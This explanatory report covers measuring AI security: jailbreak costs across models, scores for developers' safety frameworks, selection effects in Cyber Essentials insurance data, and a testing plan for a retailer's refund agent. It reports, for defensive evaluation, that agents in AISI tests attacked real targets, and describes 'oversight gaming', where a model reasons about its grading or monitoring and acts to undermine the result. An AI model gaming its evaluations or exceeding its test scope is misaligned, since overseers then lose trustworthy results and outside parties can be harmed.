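Dollars are a more useful measure of attack effort than hours, because a funder can compare them with what an attacker stands to gain. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

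GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the model family in which AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, while AISI's experts had extensive access and could invent new ones. FAR.AI therefore calls its standard a floor. Failing it means a developer has neglected known defences, but a more skilled attacker may still succeed against a developer that passes.

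The gap between models also limits what any one developer's spending can achieve. If Anthropic doubles the cost of breaking Claude, an attacker who only wants a dangerous answer can get one from Grok for $58. The retailer does not have this problem with its own agent, because a fraudster has to go through the retailer's systems to take its money.

### Scores for written promises

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which is a measure of activity. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Frameworks scored between 0 and 100% on each criterion, with more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the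 lowest, 8%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

A framework can score well and still offer poor protection. The method gives credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high, and for promising an outside audit even if the auditor is incompetent. Companies also break promises. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document containing them. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published the following month, omitted them. Other companies may do more than they write down.

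The ranking depends on what the scorers chose to measure. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Still, the scores match FAR.AI's results surprisingly well. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest and made the two models that withstood the attacks. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and xAI's model was the cheapest to break. With four companies, two of them tied on FAR.AI's test, this order would come up by chance one time in 12. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that writing a better framework makes a model harder to break, because a developer that cares about safety probably both writes firmer commitments and builds better filters.

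### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Ordinary cybersecurity has the same problem with cause and effect, but it also has insurance records. Cyber Essentials, a voluntary British scheme started in 2014, certifies basic protections such as firewalls. At the first of its two levels, an organisation assesses itself and someone verifies the answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*.

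In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech published by the UK government, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance, and that the government could now prove the scheme worked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) explains that an earlier figure, 80% fewer claims, compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same policy. That comparison is fairer because both groups had the same cover.

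Neither figure proves that the certificate prevented the losses. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, and they would have suffered fewer losses anyway. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Suppose the certificate does nothing at all, careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, and careless firms have a 10% chance:

| Group of 1,000 firms | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims a year |
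|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900, with 9 claims | 100, with 10 claims | 19 |
| Uncertified | 200, with 2 claims | 800, with 80 claims | 82 |

Certified firms could make 77% fewer claims even if the certificate were useless, because the firms that seek it may already be less likely to claim. The real selection effect could be smaller. Basic protections very probably stop some attacks, but the published figures don't show how many. Certified firms are unusual, since The Record reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Claims also miss some incidents, because a firm that got its insurance free may forget that it has any.

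The government also commissioned an independent evaluation, but some of its results are opinions. For example, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack. Respondents who had paid for a certificate may have been inclined to rate it highly.

In a more promising comparison from Clark's speech, organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. Suppliers that get certified because a customer insists haven't selected themselves in the same way, though those customers are probably careful in other ways too.

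A randomised trial could test whether certification reduces serious incidents. The government could offer free certification to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing firms and make the others wait a year. If 5% of firms normally have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate, a trial with about 1,800 firms would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What carries over to AI

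The retailer can reasonably infer that cheap, basic protections are worth having before expensive ones, but it can't assume that an AI certificate would cut its losses by 92% or 80%. The firms in the data were defending ordinary computer systems a few years ago, and attackers have improved since then. In AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the NCSC now advises treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

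The method applies to AI agents better than the numbers do. Thousands of companies will soon run agents that handle money, and an insurer could compare claims from those that limit the refunds an agent can issue with claims from those that don't. It would have to allow for companies that share a model, because one new attack could hit them all in the same week. A certificate could look excellent for ten months with few claims before a thousand arrived in the eleventh.

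The worst risks from frontier models have no claims history, so funders have to rely on performance tests and an argument for why the tests resemble the danger.

### An evaluation plan for the refund agent

The retailer can do better than that with its own agent. It already allows refunds only to the original card, which stops the agent from paying strangers. The test team therefore counts it as a failure if the agent refunds someone who is owed nothing or reveals another customer's data. The plan allows 25 staff days for testing and 15 for repairs, at $800 a day.

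Before the team starts, a fraud investigator from outside the team sets aside several batches of 1,000 varied attacks. The agent fails on 40 attacks in the first batch, a baseline failure rate of 4%. The target is at most 4 failures in a fresh batch, which would put the true failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The earlier limit of 95% for honest complaints still applies.

The retailer also needs to know what would have happened without the team. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of hijacking attempts that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. If the retailer's supplier releases a similar improvement mid-year, failures will fall sharply even if the team has done nothing. The retailer should therefore test the agent with and without the team's repairs, on both the old and new models. The table gives two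 possible outcomes.

| Failures in 1,000 new attacks | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no repairs | 40 | 40 |
| Old model, with repairs | 4 | 10 |
| New model, no repairs | 3 | 25 |
| New model, with repairs | 2 | 4 |

The agent meets its target in both outcomes. In outcome A, the repairs helped the old model but make little difference to the new one, where a gap of one failure could easily be chance, so the retailer should cut the team back to monthly tests. In outcome B, the new model still depends on the repairs, so the retailer should keep the team, and expand it if an outside attacker keeps finding serious faults that are worth the cost of fixing.

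The 4,000 trials cost $7,360 at $1.84 each, and the staff time costs $32,000, for a total of $39,360. If the team finds and fixes six serious faults, that comes to about $6,600 per fault. If a breach would cost the retailer $5 million, as assumed earlier, fixing a fault pays for itself if the fault had more than about a 1-in-760 chance of causing that breach.

The cost per fault will rise as the agent improves, because fewer faults remain, but it will also rise if the team gets lazy. To tell the difference, the fraud investigator can plant 10 known faults in a copy of the agent. If the team finds eight of them and six real ones, there were probably seven or eight real faults in all, so one or two remain. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the team finds only two of the 10 planted faults, the retailer should replace the testers before deciding whether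 testing is worth the money.

The count of incidents in use needs a similar correction. Suppose the agent made 20 wrong refunds last year and staff noticed half of them, so the retailer recorded 10. This year it made 15 and staff noticed 80%, so the retailer recorded 12. The recorded count rose even though the agent made fewer wrong refunds. The retailer can estimate the share that staff notice from the hostile emails they send to the live inbox each month, and use that estimate to adjust the count. The count should also be per 10,000 emails, since a busy Christmas could otherwise raise it even if security had not worsened.

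### How people game the measures

Once these figures decide the team's budget, the team has a reason to improve the figures rather than the agent. For example, the team can report one fault as three, which cuts the reported cost per fault by two thirds. Counting all faults fixed by the same repair as one fault prevents most of this.

The choice of attacks gives managers more room to influence the result. FAR.AI found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1,000 random attacks and 231 with 500 expert-guided ones. A manager could make the same model look safer by leaving out the expert-guided attacks.

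A developer can also train its model on attacks very similar to those in the test. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing for prompt injection, so the 18-fold improvement may not extend to attackers who work differently. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which is a good safeguard. OpenAI also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale. That is reasonable, but a company could retire a test for worse reasons, so companies should occasionally rerun retired tests and publish the results.

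A company can easily keep its written commitments if it can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout one version of its framework, and a company can't break a promise that it "may" do something. Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development, but it explained why at length, so outsiders could judge its reasons.

Incident counts fall when people stop reporting incidents or stop the activity that causes them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents attacked real targets, then resumed most of its testing around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter internet controls. The pause was sensible, but a month with no tests would have no test incidents. Incidents per thousand runs would be a fairer measure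 of whether the new controls work.

The model can also distort the result. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Changing the test team's bonuses won't fix this, but the retailer can at least compare test results with the live ledger and investigate if an agent that never fails in the sandbox keeps making wrong refunds.
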